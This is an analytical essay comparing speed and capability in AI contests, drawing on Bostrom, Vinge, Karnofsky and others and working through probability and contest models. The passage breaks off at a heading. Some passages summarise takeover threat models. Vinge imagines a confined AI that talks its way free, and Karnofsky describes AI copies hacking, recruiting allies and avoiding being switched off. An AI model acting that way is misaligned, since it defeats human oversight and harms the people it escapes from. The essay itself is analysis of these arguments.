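# Capability thresholds and speed in AI: which matters more for strategic outcomes

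## What speed, capability and threshold mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can gain an advantage over a rival by doing the same work faster or by doing work the rival cannot do at all. People who write about military competition, computer security, markets and the long-run dangers of AI disagree about which kind of advantage decides a contest. Some of this disagreement is substantive, but some arises because "speed", "capability" and "threshold" each have several meanings.

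Suppose two states, equal in all other respects, each use an AI system to search for flaws in the other's computer networks. The fast state's system checks in one hour what the slow state's system checks in ten. But the slow state's system can find a kind of flaw that the fast one does not, such as a subtle error in how a program encrypts its messages. If the networks are full of ordinary flaws, the fast state probably gets in first. If both states have already repaired those flaws, the fast state only finishes its search sooner, without finding anything. However, the fast system might miss the encryption error in a single search but find it in ten, which it can run in the time the slow system takes to run one.

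### Speed and throughput

Most of these systems run on large language models, which produce text, computer code and commands for other software one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from USCC, a US congressional commission on China, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into "un", "believe" and "able". A model chooses each token based on all the tokens before it, so it cannot write one until it has written the one before.

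Serial speed is how fast one copy of a system gets through steps that each have to wait for the last. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, uses the phrase "serial token generation speed" and treats it as something an operator can increase, with the same model, by paying more per token.

Throughput is the total work that all copies of a system do in a given time. TDWI (2026) says it is usually measured in requests or tokens per second, and contrasts it with latency, the time one user waits for an answer. The gap between throughput and serial speed comes from the hardware. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online post written when Nvidia's H100 was the newest AI chip, illustrates this with a calculation. A typical language model might put each token through 200 matrix multiplications in sequence, and each multiplication takes at least about 100 microseconds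 if the chip is running near full capacity. That makes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second, for any one conversation. The chip can serve many other conversations in the same 20 milliseconds. Buying more chips therefore raises throughput roughly in proportion, but does much less to shorten the wait for a single long answer.

The post's figures are old. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on specialised chips. InfoQ (2026) puts this at about fifteen times the speed of earlier versions. The model still has to generate each token after the one before it.

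In a book on superhuman minds, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts them into fast, collective and qualitatively better ones. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the book, notes that a baker can likewise improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. Halving the time for one cake raises serial speed. Opening nine more kitchens raises throughput, but a customer who wants one cake waits as long as before. The post also compares how quickly one person working at ten times normal speed and ten ordinary people would find a fact on the internet. The sped-up person finds it in a tenth of the usual time, while the ten people find it only a bit sooner than one of them would alone, unless they work out a clever way to divide the search.

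Tokens per second can also mislead as a measure of how fast work gets done. OpenAI estimates the duration of a coding task by adding four things: the time the model takes to write its output, the time it takes to read its input, the running time of any tools it calls, and network delays. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes, of which the model spends 60 writing and 40 waiting for tests to run. If the model writes ten times faster, the task still takes 46 minutes. The fast state in the opening case is fast in a stronger sense, because its system finishes the whole search in a tenth of the time.

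In this report, speed means how fast a finished system works. People who talk about "the speed of AI" often mean how quickly new models overtake old ones, which is different. AI can improve quickly even if every model works slowly, and the reverse is also possible. The two are linked in AI research, where faster systems might speed up improvement.

### Reach and reliability

Capability is which tasks a system can do, and how well, given ample time. It has two parts, reach and reliability, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable definition of each. McFadyen and most of her co-authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The team gave each model five independent runs at each task and counted the task as unlocked if at least two runs solved it, so a single lucky success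 was not enough. Reach is the share of tasks a model unlocks, and reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those unlocked tasks.

If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks in at least two of five runs each, its reach is 40%. Those 40 tasks account for 200 runs, and if 160 of those runs succeed, its reliability is 80%. Similarly, a home cook whose soufflé has risen in two of five tries has soufflés within reach. A chef whose soufflés rise 19 times in 20 has the same reach on that dish but is far more reliable.

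The two-in-five rule is a convention, and the choice of cutoff matters. Under this rule, a task that a model solves in only one of five runs counts as beyond its capability. A hospital would want such a task excluded, but one success in five might be enough for an attacker who needs to get in only once and can tell when he has.

### Three kinds of threshold

Writers on AI use "threshold" in at least three senses. A performance threshold is a point at which measured ability rises sharply. For example, scores on a test might stay near zero for years, then climb most of the way to full marks within one or two model generations. A consequence threshold is a point at which a small gain in ability greatly changes the outcome, even if ability rises smoothly. A policy threshold is a level of ability or computation at which a developer or a law requires new precautions.

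Chess programs crossed a consequence threshold without crossing a policy threshold or a sizeable performance threshold. According to AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, they took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Their progress was fairly even. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked at the rating of the best program from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump worth more than ten years of ordinary progress; the one notable jump, in 2008, was worth four. They crossed a consequence threshold when the best program became able to win a match against the best human. For anyone with a stake in that match, a modest gain in rating at that point mattered more than a much larger gain at beginner level. There was no policy threshold, because nobody had set a chess rating at which new precautions began.

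A policy threshold can also exist without a capability threshold. If a law attaches duties to models above a certain amount of computation, those duties apply to a model just over the line even if it can do no more than a model just under it.

The choice between speed and capability also has practical consequences for policy thresholds. When OpenAI released Codex-Spark, it judged that the model had no plausible chance of reaching the company's threshold for "high capability" in cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI cites its evaluations of cyber and other capabilities for that judgement and does not cite speed as a factor. That is reasonable if capability is what matters, but if enough speed can substitute for capability, a dangerous system could stay below a threshold that ignores speed.

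### Compute and verifiers

Training compute is the computation used to build a model. USCC explains that during training, a model learns to recognise patterns from very large collections of text, images or other data. Inference compute is the computation that the finished model uses on a task, often counted in tokens. A developer pays for a training run once and for inference every time somebody uses the model.

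Inference compute is an amount of work, not a speed. For a given model, generating a million tokens requires roughly the same computation at any speed. It takes about five and a half hours at 50 tokens a second and about seventeen minutes at 1,000 tokens a second.

McFadyen and colleagues distinguish between using those tokens in one long attempt, in which the model can plan, test and correct itself, and splitting them across several shorter attempts that run in parallel. Serial speed limits how many tokens one attempt can use before a deadline, while throughput limits how many attempts can run at once.

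Many attempts are of little use, though, unless something picks out the correct one. A verifier is whatever tells a correct attempt from a wrong one, such as a set of tests for a computer program, a checker for mathematical proofs, or a human or machine judge. McFadyen and colleagues ran their experiment with and without feedback from a verifier. In one condition, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved, and had to judge for itself whether it was done. Test programs marked the software tasks, while a second language model, which could make mistakes, marked the answers to exam questions.

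The two states hunting for flaws get a good verifier with almost no extra work, because a break-in either works or fails, though a failed one may alert the defender. A general who wants to pick the best of a hundred machine-written campaign plans has no comparable verifier.

### Why speed and capability are hard to separate

A faster system can use the time it saves to think longer before it answers, or to make more attempts and keep the best. Either may let it do a task it otherwise could not. Repetition helps only if a single attempt has some chance of success. For example, if one attempt in ten succeeds, many independent attempts will probably include a success.

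A model that fails a test may still be capable of the task, because testers have to limit how many tokens it can use and it may only have run out. McFadyen and colleagues compare the usual limits to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, they give one million tokens as the commonly used limit, and they allowed ten million. If two models differ only in speed and one is ten times faster, it can use ten million tokens by a deadline that allows the other only one million. What looks like a difference in capability between them may therefore be a difference in speed.

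More capable models also tend to be slower, because developers often make models more capable by making them larger, and larger models write more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's results, the speed at which an operator can run a standard model falls roughly with the square root of its size. A model four times as large therefore runs at about half the speed on the same chips. To recover that speed through faster chip memory alone, an operator would need roughly eight times the memory bandwidth, since speed rises only with the cube root of bandwidth. Codex-Spark is fast partly because it runs on special chips and partly because it is a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT‑5.3‑Codex, so the two models differ in capability as well as speed.

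Speed can change without any change in capability. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a setting that runs the same Claude model up to two and a half times faster, at a higher price, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". The company also offers an "effort" setting, which controls how many tokens the model uses for an answer. Lowering the effort also brings the answer sooner but makes it less thorough, so a user can't tell from response time alone which setting was changed.

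Comparing two systems' speeds also requires a task that both can do. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any language model, but that doesn't imply it would outperform one at anything else.

### Three positions

One position is that capability matters more than speed. It holds that some tasks become possible only above a certain level of ability, that these tasks tend to decide contests, and that no amount of speed makes up for falling short of that level. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lean this way in an online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing that intelligence is "probably subject to threshold effects". They were arguing against a different claim, that racing ahead with AI is safe so long as the best systems use up most of the world's computing hardware, but their reasoning also applies here. They say the passage from chimpanzee to human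 intelligence was gradual but still too fast for other animals to adapt. They add that a single AI which needs a large part of the world's computing power might be clever enough to design the algorithms and chips for a thousand others that think thousands of times faster than people. In that case greater capability would lead to greater speed, and the slow state in the opening case might not stay slow.

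The opposite position is that speed and numbers can substitute for capability. A laboratory with a noisy instrument can match one with a precise instrument by repeating the measurement, provided the errors average out. Much difficult work may be similar, consisting of many small steps that a modest system can do, with errors that more checking would catch. Anyone who holds this view needs to estimate how much extra speed makes up for a given gap in capability. If a small gap takes ten times the speed and a large one takes a million times, substitution is possible in principle but useless to the fast state.

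The remaining position is that the answer depends on the task, which is useful only if we can name the features that matter. The definitions above suggest three candidates: whether a good verifier exists, whether the work splits into parts that can run in parallel, and whether the weaker system has any chance of succeeding on a single attempt. If these are the right features, the fast state should do well at finding ordinary flaws, because it can check whether each attempt succeeded and divide the search among many copies. It should make no progress on the encryption error if its chance per attempt is zero, but it might close the gap entirely if that chance is one in a hundred.

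## Thought experiments on whether a faster mind can match a better one

If a weaker system has no chance of solving a problem, running it faster won't help. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge illustrated this with a dog's mind sped up enormously. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" could ever produce the kind of insight people have. He gave no argument for an answer, though he plainly expected it to be no.

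The question comes in the middle of a passage about how much speed can achieve. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought this impractical. He imagined a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take about five minutes of the masters' time. Vinge argued that, over some years of subjective time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

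Vinge called a mind equivalent to a human one but faster "weak superhumanity", and one that was more than just faster "strong superhumanity". So even Vinge thought speed alone could win a high-stakes contest between equally intelligent sides, though he doubted it could make up for a difference in kind.

The sped-up dog is a persuasive example partly because a dog's mind is limited in so many ways other than speed. The dog has no language to record what it learns, so its thousandth year would probably start from about where its tenth did. It isn't looking for human insights and couldn't recognise one, so it has no verifier. It would also spend most of its time waiting, because the world around it would barely move. The example is much weaker evidence against the value of speed for a mind that can write down its results, test them and build on them.

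Vinge also assumed, perhaps wrongly, that the gap between people and a much better mind resembles the gap between dogs and people. If people have some general ability to reason that dogs lack, and an AI system shares it, the system may be able to do what a better mind does, but more slowly.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom developed the distinction further in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. Bostrom's example is a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would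 be alive there at the same time.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". This is the hardest of the three to define, and Bostrom explains it through animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people, and ants have large, well-ordered societies. None of these animals has anything like human abstract reasoning, so he concludes that size and numbers can't account for the difference. He also mentions people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise simple tunes but are otherwise normal. A mind can evidently have high general ability and still lack a particular faculty, and Bostrom suggests there may be useful faculties that no human has.

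Bostrom then compares what each form can do as it stands, which he calls its direct reach. (This is looser than the reach that McFadyen and colleagues measured, the share of test tasks that a model solves dependably.) Speed is best for long series of steps that must happen in order, and numbers are best for work that splits into parts. Quality is "in some vague sense" the most capable, because it could solve problems that the other two in practice could not. Bostrom expects these to be problems whose parts all depend on one another and whose steps nobody can check separately. He doubts that an office building full of hacks could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote, and he thinks some strategic thinking may be similar.

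Part of the hacks' difficulty is selection. If each had a tiny chance of writing a masterpiece, enough of them would eventually produce one, but somebody would still have to find it. The general with a hundred campaign plans is worse off, because he might have to fight a war to learn which plan was good.

Bostrom allows that a speed superintelligence might solve some problems that a loose collective could not. *Superintelligence 5* goes further and suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, because it doesn't need to divide the work or pass messages. A group might still have an advantage if its members have different knowledge and approaches, although a single fast mind could also try different approaches one after another. An operator who could choose between one AI system at a hundred times normal speed and a hundred copies at normal speed should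 therefore usually prefer the fast one. In practice, hardware makes the hundred copies much easier to get.

### Building the better mind first

Bostrom also describes indirect reach, which is what a mind could do by first building other kinds of mind. He argues that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. Present-day humanity has it too, if people can eventually build any form of superintelligence.

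If Bostrom is right, the claim that a faster mind can never match a better one is too strong, because a fast mind that can't solve a problem might design a mind that can. Vinge allowed for this in brackets, adding that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it at high speed, "we might see something different". A dog can't do the rewiring, but a fast system with the skills of a good AI researcher perhaps could.

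The argument therefore needs a minimum level of ability, and the online reading group on Bostrom's book touched on where that might lie. Under *Superintelligence 6*, one participant suggested that a machine with low-quality intelligence but ample other resources might work on improving that quality. By the time its intelligence matched a human's in quality, it would be well ahead overall. A reply raised the possibility that the ability to use those resources would jump suddenly, since a machine below human level might not be able to read at all. Fast access to libraries would not help such a machine until it learned to read.

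Even above that minimum, the fast mind needs time. *Superintelligence 6* sets out Bostrom's account of how quickly a system's intelligence grows:

growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Faster thinking increases optimisation power but does not in itself lower recalcitrance. Suppose that building the better mind takes 50 years of human-level thought and one year of making chips and running experiments, which faster thinking can't shorten. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would finish the thinking in 18 days but would still need the year for chips and experiments. The better mind would therefore arrive soon enough to matter in a rivalry that lasts a decade, but too late for one that lasts a week.

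Equal indirect reach also doesn't determine which mind develops the other's advantage first. The better mind can spend the same year designing faster hardware. If the faster mind builds a better successor in time, it wins because of the successor's greater capability, and its speed matters because it produced that capability. The faster mind also has to be confident that the successor will side with it.

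### Can a general reasoner carry out any procedure?

A more ambitious reply to Vinge is that differences in quality between minds are really differences in speed. The argument starts from the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. As far as anyone knows, it can compute anything that any computer can. A person with a pencil can follow the same rules, so with enough time and paper, a person could in principle compute whatever a better mind computes.

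I'd accept the principle, but it gives the weaker side very little help in a contest.

Deadlines are the most obvious obstacle to a faster mind matching a better one. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token. A person who did one operation a second without sleeping would need about 6,300 years to produce one token by hand. At a million times that speed, one token would take a little over two days, and a hundred-token answer would take more than seven months. Someone who understood what the model was doing might find shortcuts, but the weaker mind lacks that understanding.

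Memory is another obstacle. The parameters alone would fill 200 million pages at 500 numbers a page, while people can hold only four or five items in mind at once. Vinge wrote about immortality that a mind that stays at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". He wasn't discussing fast minds, but if he was right, a mind running at a million times human speed would reach that point sooner, because it would live through three thousand years in about a day. His remark is only a guess about how minds age, though, and an operator could restart an AI system from a fresh copy every hour. The new copy would then know only what the old one had saved in a form the new one could use.

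A fast mind can make up for frequent errors by repeating its work. One participant in the reading group, who had imitated a Turing machine in a class, doubted that even a massive team could do it accurately for long. Another replied that if people get 5% of steps wrong, they can organise the work to tolerate mistakes. Someone with that error rate has essentially no chance of completing a thousand steps without a slip. If they do every step nine times and take the majority answer, the chance rises to about 97%, provided the mistakes are independent. This takes nine times as much work, which someone working nine times as fast could do in the same time.

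But the person also has to know which procedure to follow. A participant in the same discussion imagined giving a monkey an absurdly fast universal computer. The monkey would know that it wanted unlimited bananas but not how to use the computer to get them. The participant expected to do better than the monkey with the same machine, but still to be limited by their own ability to choose algorithms.

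Trying every possible procedure is a poor way for a faster mind to match a better one, because each extra binary digit in a program doubles the number of programs to try. A millionfold speedup is about twenty doublings, so it extends the search to programs only about twenty digits longer, the length of two or three letters of ordinary text. The search also needs a verifier to recognise the right program.

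The universality reply undermines the idea that there are thoughts a human-level reasoner could never have, but we can't use it to predict which of two such reasoners would win a competition. Two modern language models may both be universal in this sense, since either can write and run a program, yet one may find a flaw in an hour that the other wouldn't find in a century.

### Where speed and quality blend

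Speed and quality of thought can overlap more than people sometimes assume. Vinge, for example, described part of the human advantage over animals as speed. He wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster.

A participant in the reading group used graph cuts to show how speed and quality can still have different effects. A cut divides the points of a network into two groups, and its size is the number of links between them. Suppose a user needs a cut within 15% of the largest possible size. A program that guarantees only a cut within 20% may have to try every division, and a network of just 50 points has more than 500 trillion of them. Making the program 10% faster speeds up every task by 10%. Improving its guarantee from 20% to 12% leaves most tasks taking as long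 as before, but makes this one easy when it had been practically impossible. The participant wondered how much progress in machine learning was of this second kind, and how much was extra speed applied to methods that had previously needed too much computation to tune.

Another participant gave cases that are harder to classify. Some search methods take a number of steps proportional to *n*², where *n* is the number of items, while better ones need about *n* log *n*. For a million items, that is about 50,000 times fewer steps. A program that searched possible designs or theorems that much faster could easily pass for a cleverer one, even though the gain looks like one of speed. The commenter zera alexander made a similar point about an AI system that improves its own design. If the system came to make decisions in logarithmic time, where doubling the size of the problem adds only a fixed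 amount of work, a better method would have moved it a long way towards speed superintelligence.

In clinical trials, quantity can substitute for quality. A trial that adapts its plan as results come in seems better designed than a conventional one, but researchers can reach equally sound conclusions with a conventional design if they run more trials. Doing so takes more patients, money and time.

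I think the useful difference between a faster mind and a better one is how evenly the gain is spread across tasks. Ten times the serial speed cuts thinking time tenfold on every task the system could already do. A better method might save no time on one task and cut it by a factor of a trillion on another. To compare a faster AI system with a better one, we therefore have to know which tasks will decide the contest, and an average over many tasks could easily mislead.

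### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that AI systems wouldn't need to be smarter than people to overpower them. He supposed that a developer had trained the first system with roughly human-level skills. Because training takes far more computation than running the finished system, he estimated that the hardware used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. If those copies all set out to disempower humanity, they could earn money, break into computers, recruit human allies and establish a base where nobody could switch them off.

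Karnofsky was writing about a conflict between AI systems and people, who can't copy themselves. If both sides are AI systems of similar size with equal hardware, they can run similar numbers of copies, so neither gains an advantage from copying. One side does gain an advantage if it has more chips or a smaller model. A model a quarter the size needs roughly a quarter of the computation per token, so its owner can run about four times as many copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky's argument doesn't show whether this extra throughput outweighs the larger model's greater ability, because the two sides in his scenario are about equally able. It does make it plausible that human-level skills are enough for many of the things that win conflicts, such as fraud, hacking and persuasion.

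It is also uncertain how much the extra copies add. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, the commenter PhilGoetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. By his count, total significant output didn't depend on the number of scientists. He blamed the way science is organised, saying that the scientific community can't absorb most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), said the field went within a few years from simple measurements to stacking flawless layers and then destroying the surface beneath them. The same commenter doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

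If easy discoveries have run out, both AI systems face only hard ones, and the system with more copies still gets through them sooner. If the trouble is organisation, the extra copies may add almost nothing. Bostrom expects groups of identical programs to have less of this trouble, since they would share a goal and could share what they learn. But identical copies are likely to share blind spots, which would weaken the main advantage that *Superintelligence 5* attributes to a group. PhilGoetz's figures depend on lists of famous advances, and people may remember a fixed number of those per generation, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact decline.

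### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Adding intelligence may also bring less power than these arguments suppose. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in more detail why it might not. He imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed, and asked what would still limit them. He compared their situation to that of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from hiring more pilots.

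Amodei listed five limits on how fast AI could improve medicine and much else. The outside world runs at its own speed, so cells would still take as long to grow. Data may be missing. Some systems are so chaotic that no intelligence can predict them much better than today's computers do. People impose constraints through laws and habits, and the laws of physics impose others. He didn't consider which of two AI systems would win a contest.

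Slow experiments hold back a system that is only faster more than one that is more capable. Suppose two systems are developing a new material, and each round normally takes one hour of thinking and 23 hours of laboratory work. One system thinks ten times faster, which saves 54 minutes per round. The other chooses its experiments well enough to need only half as many, so it finishes in half the usual time. When trials are slow or scarce, wasting fewer of them helps more, and that requires capability. Missing data also favors the more capable system, unless the data contain no answer at all, in which case neither system gains.

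Chaos can favour the faster system. If neither system can forecast next week's events, the better one loses much of its advantage in planning, and the one that notices a change and responds first may do better. Human constraints favour neither speed nor capability as such. If a regulator takes a month to grant approval, both systems must wait, and a system willing to ignore the regulator gains an advantage unrelated to how well it thinks.

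Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time, for example by devising quicker experiments. A fast system can do that too, if it is able to design them. Otherwise, it will spend most of the time it saves waiting for laboratory results.

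## Models of how small gains can decide a contest

A faster but weaker system can try again while its rival is still on its first attempt. How much this helps depends on the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If that chance is *p*, one attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Therefore:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

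Many tasks consist of steps that all have to go right. If each step succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the probabilities multiply:

chance of completing *n* steps in a row = *q*ⁿ

Suppose that breaking into a network takes 20 steps and that one wrong step ruins the attempt. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of its attempts, because 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 82%. With ten attempts, the weaker system has a 73% chance of at least one success, and with 14 its chance is slightly higher than the stronger system's chance in a single attempt. If a deadline leaves the stronger system time for only one attempt, the weaker system can therefore make up the difference by working 14 times as fast or by running as 14 parallel copies. But a system that gets each step right only half the time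 would need about 1.8 million attempts to match the stronger system's 82%.

The extra speed required rises steeply as tasks get longer:

| Steps in the task | Success in one attempt at 90% per step | Success in one attempt at 99% per step | Attempts the weaker system needs to match the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 6 |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 14 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 67% | 75 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | about 17,000 |

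This is one way a smooth gain can produce a consequence threshold. If a system's success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, its success rate on a 100-step task rises from almost zero to more than a third, without any jump in its ability at a single step.

The weaker system needs less of a speed advantage in a race than under a deadline. If the first side to finish the 20-step task wins, the weaker system needs only about five times the speed for an even chance. It can then finish five attempts by the time the stronger system completes its first, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 48%.

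The weaker system also does far better if it can check each step before going on. Two tries at a step with a 90% success rate give a 99% chance of getting it right, so a system that can retry each step once matches the stronger system exactly. Even the system that fails at each step half the time needs at most seven tries per step to match it, or 140 tries in all, instead of 1.8 million complete attempts. A verifier for each step can therefore help much more than a large increase in speed.

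### When more attempts stop helping

The calculation for repeated attempts assumes that attempts are independent, that failures carry no penalty and that the system can detect a success, but each of these assumptions is often false.

A system with an average success rate of 12% might have a 12% chance on every task, or it might always solve 12% of tasks and never solve the rest, in which case repeated attempts are useless. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a system can't solve half the tasks and has a 24% chance per attempt on each of the others. Its average is still 12%, but ten attempts would solve only 47% of the tasks, compared with 72% if it had a 12% chance on every task, and no number of attempts would solve more than half. Experiments have shown that language models can gain a lot from repeated attempts, but the average success rate alone doesn't determine how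 much.

Failures can also be costly. Suppose each failed break-in has a probability *d* of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens gets in with probability:

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If the defender notices one failure in five, the weaker system has a 41% chance of success, no matter how fast it works. It would match the stronger system's 82% only if the defender noticed about 3% of failures. When the defender notices one failure in five, the system that gets half its steps right has roughly one chance in 200,000.

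The same formula applies to an unreliable verifier. Suppose the verifier passes every correct answer and a share *d* of the wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer that passes. If 10% of wrong answers pass, the weaker system's submission is right 58% of the time, and more attempts don't raise that figure. Without a verifier, the system has to pick an answer blindly, and its chance of being right returns to 12%.

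If only one attempt is possible, the two systems' chances of success are 12% and 82%, and speed does not change them. For instance, a state that launches a surprise attack may never get to launch another. Speed could still help beforehand if the state has a realistic simulation, because it can rehearse many times and fail without real consequences.

### Chain reactions and chimpanzees

A small gain can also matter a great deal when its effects compound. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with nuclear fission in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. After a thousand generations, a thousand neutrons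 dwindle to almost nothing if the factor is 0.99 but grow to about 21 million if it is 1.01. Adding a little uranium moves the factor smoothly from just below one to just above it, without changing how individual neutrons behave.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a similar feedback loop could start once AI systems can build smarter AI systems. In a simple version, each improvement leads to another that is *r* times as large. If *r* is less than one, a first improvement of size 1 eventually yields a total of 1 ÷ (1 − *r*), which is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is one or more, the total grows without limit until something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, stops it.

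In a chain reaction, the multiplication factor determines whether the reaction grows or dies out, and the time between generations determines how quickly. If the factor is below one, shorter generations only make the reaction die out sooner. By the same reasoning, running an AI researcher faster would not start runaway growth if each improvement it found led to a smaller one. In practice, speed and the multiplication factor may be harder to separate, because a faster researcher might find improvements that a slower one would never have had time to look for.

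Yudkowsky and Soares compare people with chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence has a threshold of this sort. The two brains have the same main parts, and people have no extra module for engineering. The wiring differs somewhat, and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main anatomical difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. It grew gradually, yet only people have gone to the moon.

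They concede that they don't know which change in this comparison carried people across the threshold. It may have been communication, abstract thought, or several abilities that each had to be good enough. They also accept that language and science may not work as thresholds for AI, since models had some knowledge of both from the start. They suggest that AI might lack another ability, such as long-term memory, and might improve abruptly once it gains that ability.

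Brain size is an especially poor guide. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves estimate, using an unofficial figure for GPT-4, that language models grew a thousandfold in about four years. That is like repeating the increase from chimpanzee to human brain size five or six times. Models improved greatly over that time, but if one such increase were enough to cross the threshold, they should have crossed it already.

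Much of the human advantage also comes from accumulated knowledge. People had roughly modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket, and a person who grew up without other people's knowledge would not get far towards building one. The threshold people crossed may therefore have been the ability to pass on knowledge, and AI systems already receive a great deal of human knowledge in training. Natural selection never rewarded chimpanzees for engineering, but developers constantly test their models for useful skills, so they are more likely to notice a weak version of an ability and improve it step by step.

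So the comparison is decent evidence that gradual changes in a mind can have abrupt consequences, at least on the timescale of evolution. It is weak evidence that AI will reach another point where this happens, and it doesn't show where that point would be.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their main argument, that anyone who builds superintelligence will cause everyone's death, doesn't depend on thresholds. It requires only that AI systems keep improving, quickly or slowly, until they surpass people. They care about thresholds because thresholds leave less time to react. Thresholds matter more in a contest between two AI developers, because without them a rival a few months behind might have only a slightly weaker system and could still compete.

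### How much a small edge is worth

Whether the slightly weaker side can hold its own depends on how the contest turns strength into victory. One widely used model, which *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) credits to work by Tullock in 1980, gives each side a chance of winning that depends on its strength raised to a power. If the two sides have strengths *a* and *b*, then:

chance that the first side wins = *a*ᵐ ÷ (*a*ᵐ + *b*ᵐ)

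Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so doubling both changes nothing. The exponent *m* sets how heavily the contest rewards being stronger. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), which uses the formula to describe combat, calls a contest "rich-rewarding" if the exponent is above one and "poor-rewarding" if it is below one. The stronger side's chance of winning is:

| Exponent | 1% stronger | 10% stronger | Twice as strong |
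|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 51% | 59% |
| 1 | 50.2% | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 50.5% | 55% | 80% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 62% | 99% | almost 100% |

A 10% edge barely helps when the exponent is one but almost decides the contest when it is 50. Some financial markets reward speed this steeply because the first order to arrive can take the whole trade.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies a related model to two players, a frontrunner and a rival, who each choose between racing to build superintelligence and pausing. It uses an S-shaped logistic curve and a number σ for technological uncertainty. As σ approaches zero, the smallest advantage in capability brings certain victory, so low uncertainty has the same effect as a high exponent. A player who races while the other pauses also gains a boost of (1 − *s*)/σ, where *s* is how much safety the racer keeps. The paper sets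 *s* at 0.85, which makes the boost 0.15 when σ is 1 and 1.5 when σ is 0.1. Lower uncertainty therefore also increases the reward for developing AI faster.

These models can't establish the exponent or the uncertainty in any real contest. A large number of rounds raises the exponent. Suppose a side that is 10% stronger wins 52.4% of rounds, as it would with an exponent of one, and that whoever wins most rounds wins the contest. The stronger side then wins about 68% of contests with 101 rounds and about 93% of contests with 1,001 rounds, because luck averages out over more rounds.

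Repetition therefore helps the weaker side in some contests and hurts it in others. An attacker who needs to get in only once gains from every extra attempt. But a trader or general on the weaker side who has to come out ahead over hundreds of engagements does worse the longer the contest lasts.

The formula also doesn't specify how to measure strength. If we define it as speed multiplied by capability, we assume that ten times the speed makes up for a tenfold deficit in capability. That would be reasonable for sorting documents but badly wrong for the 100-step task, where a system that gets each step right 90% of the time needs some 17,000 attempts to match one that gets each step right 99% of the time. The model is useful for working out what follows from an edge once we know its size, but it can't convert speed into capability.

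### Can gradual progress lead to domination?

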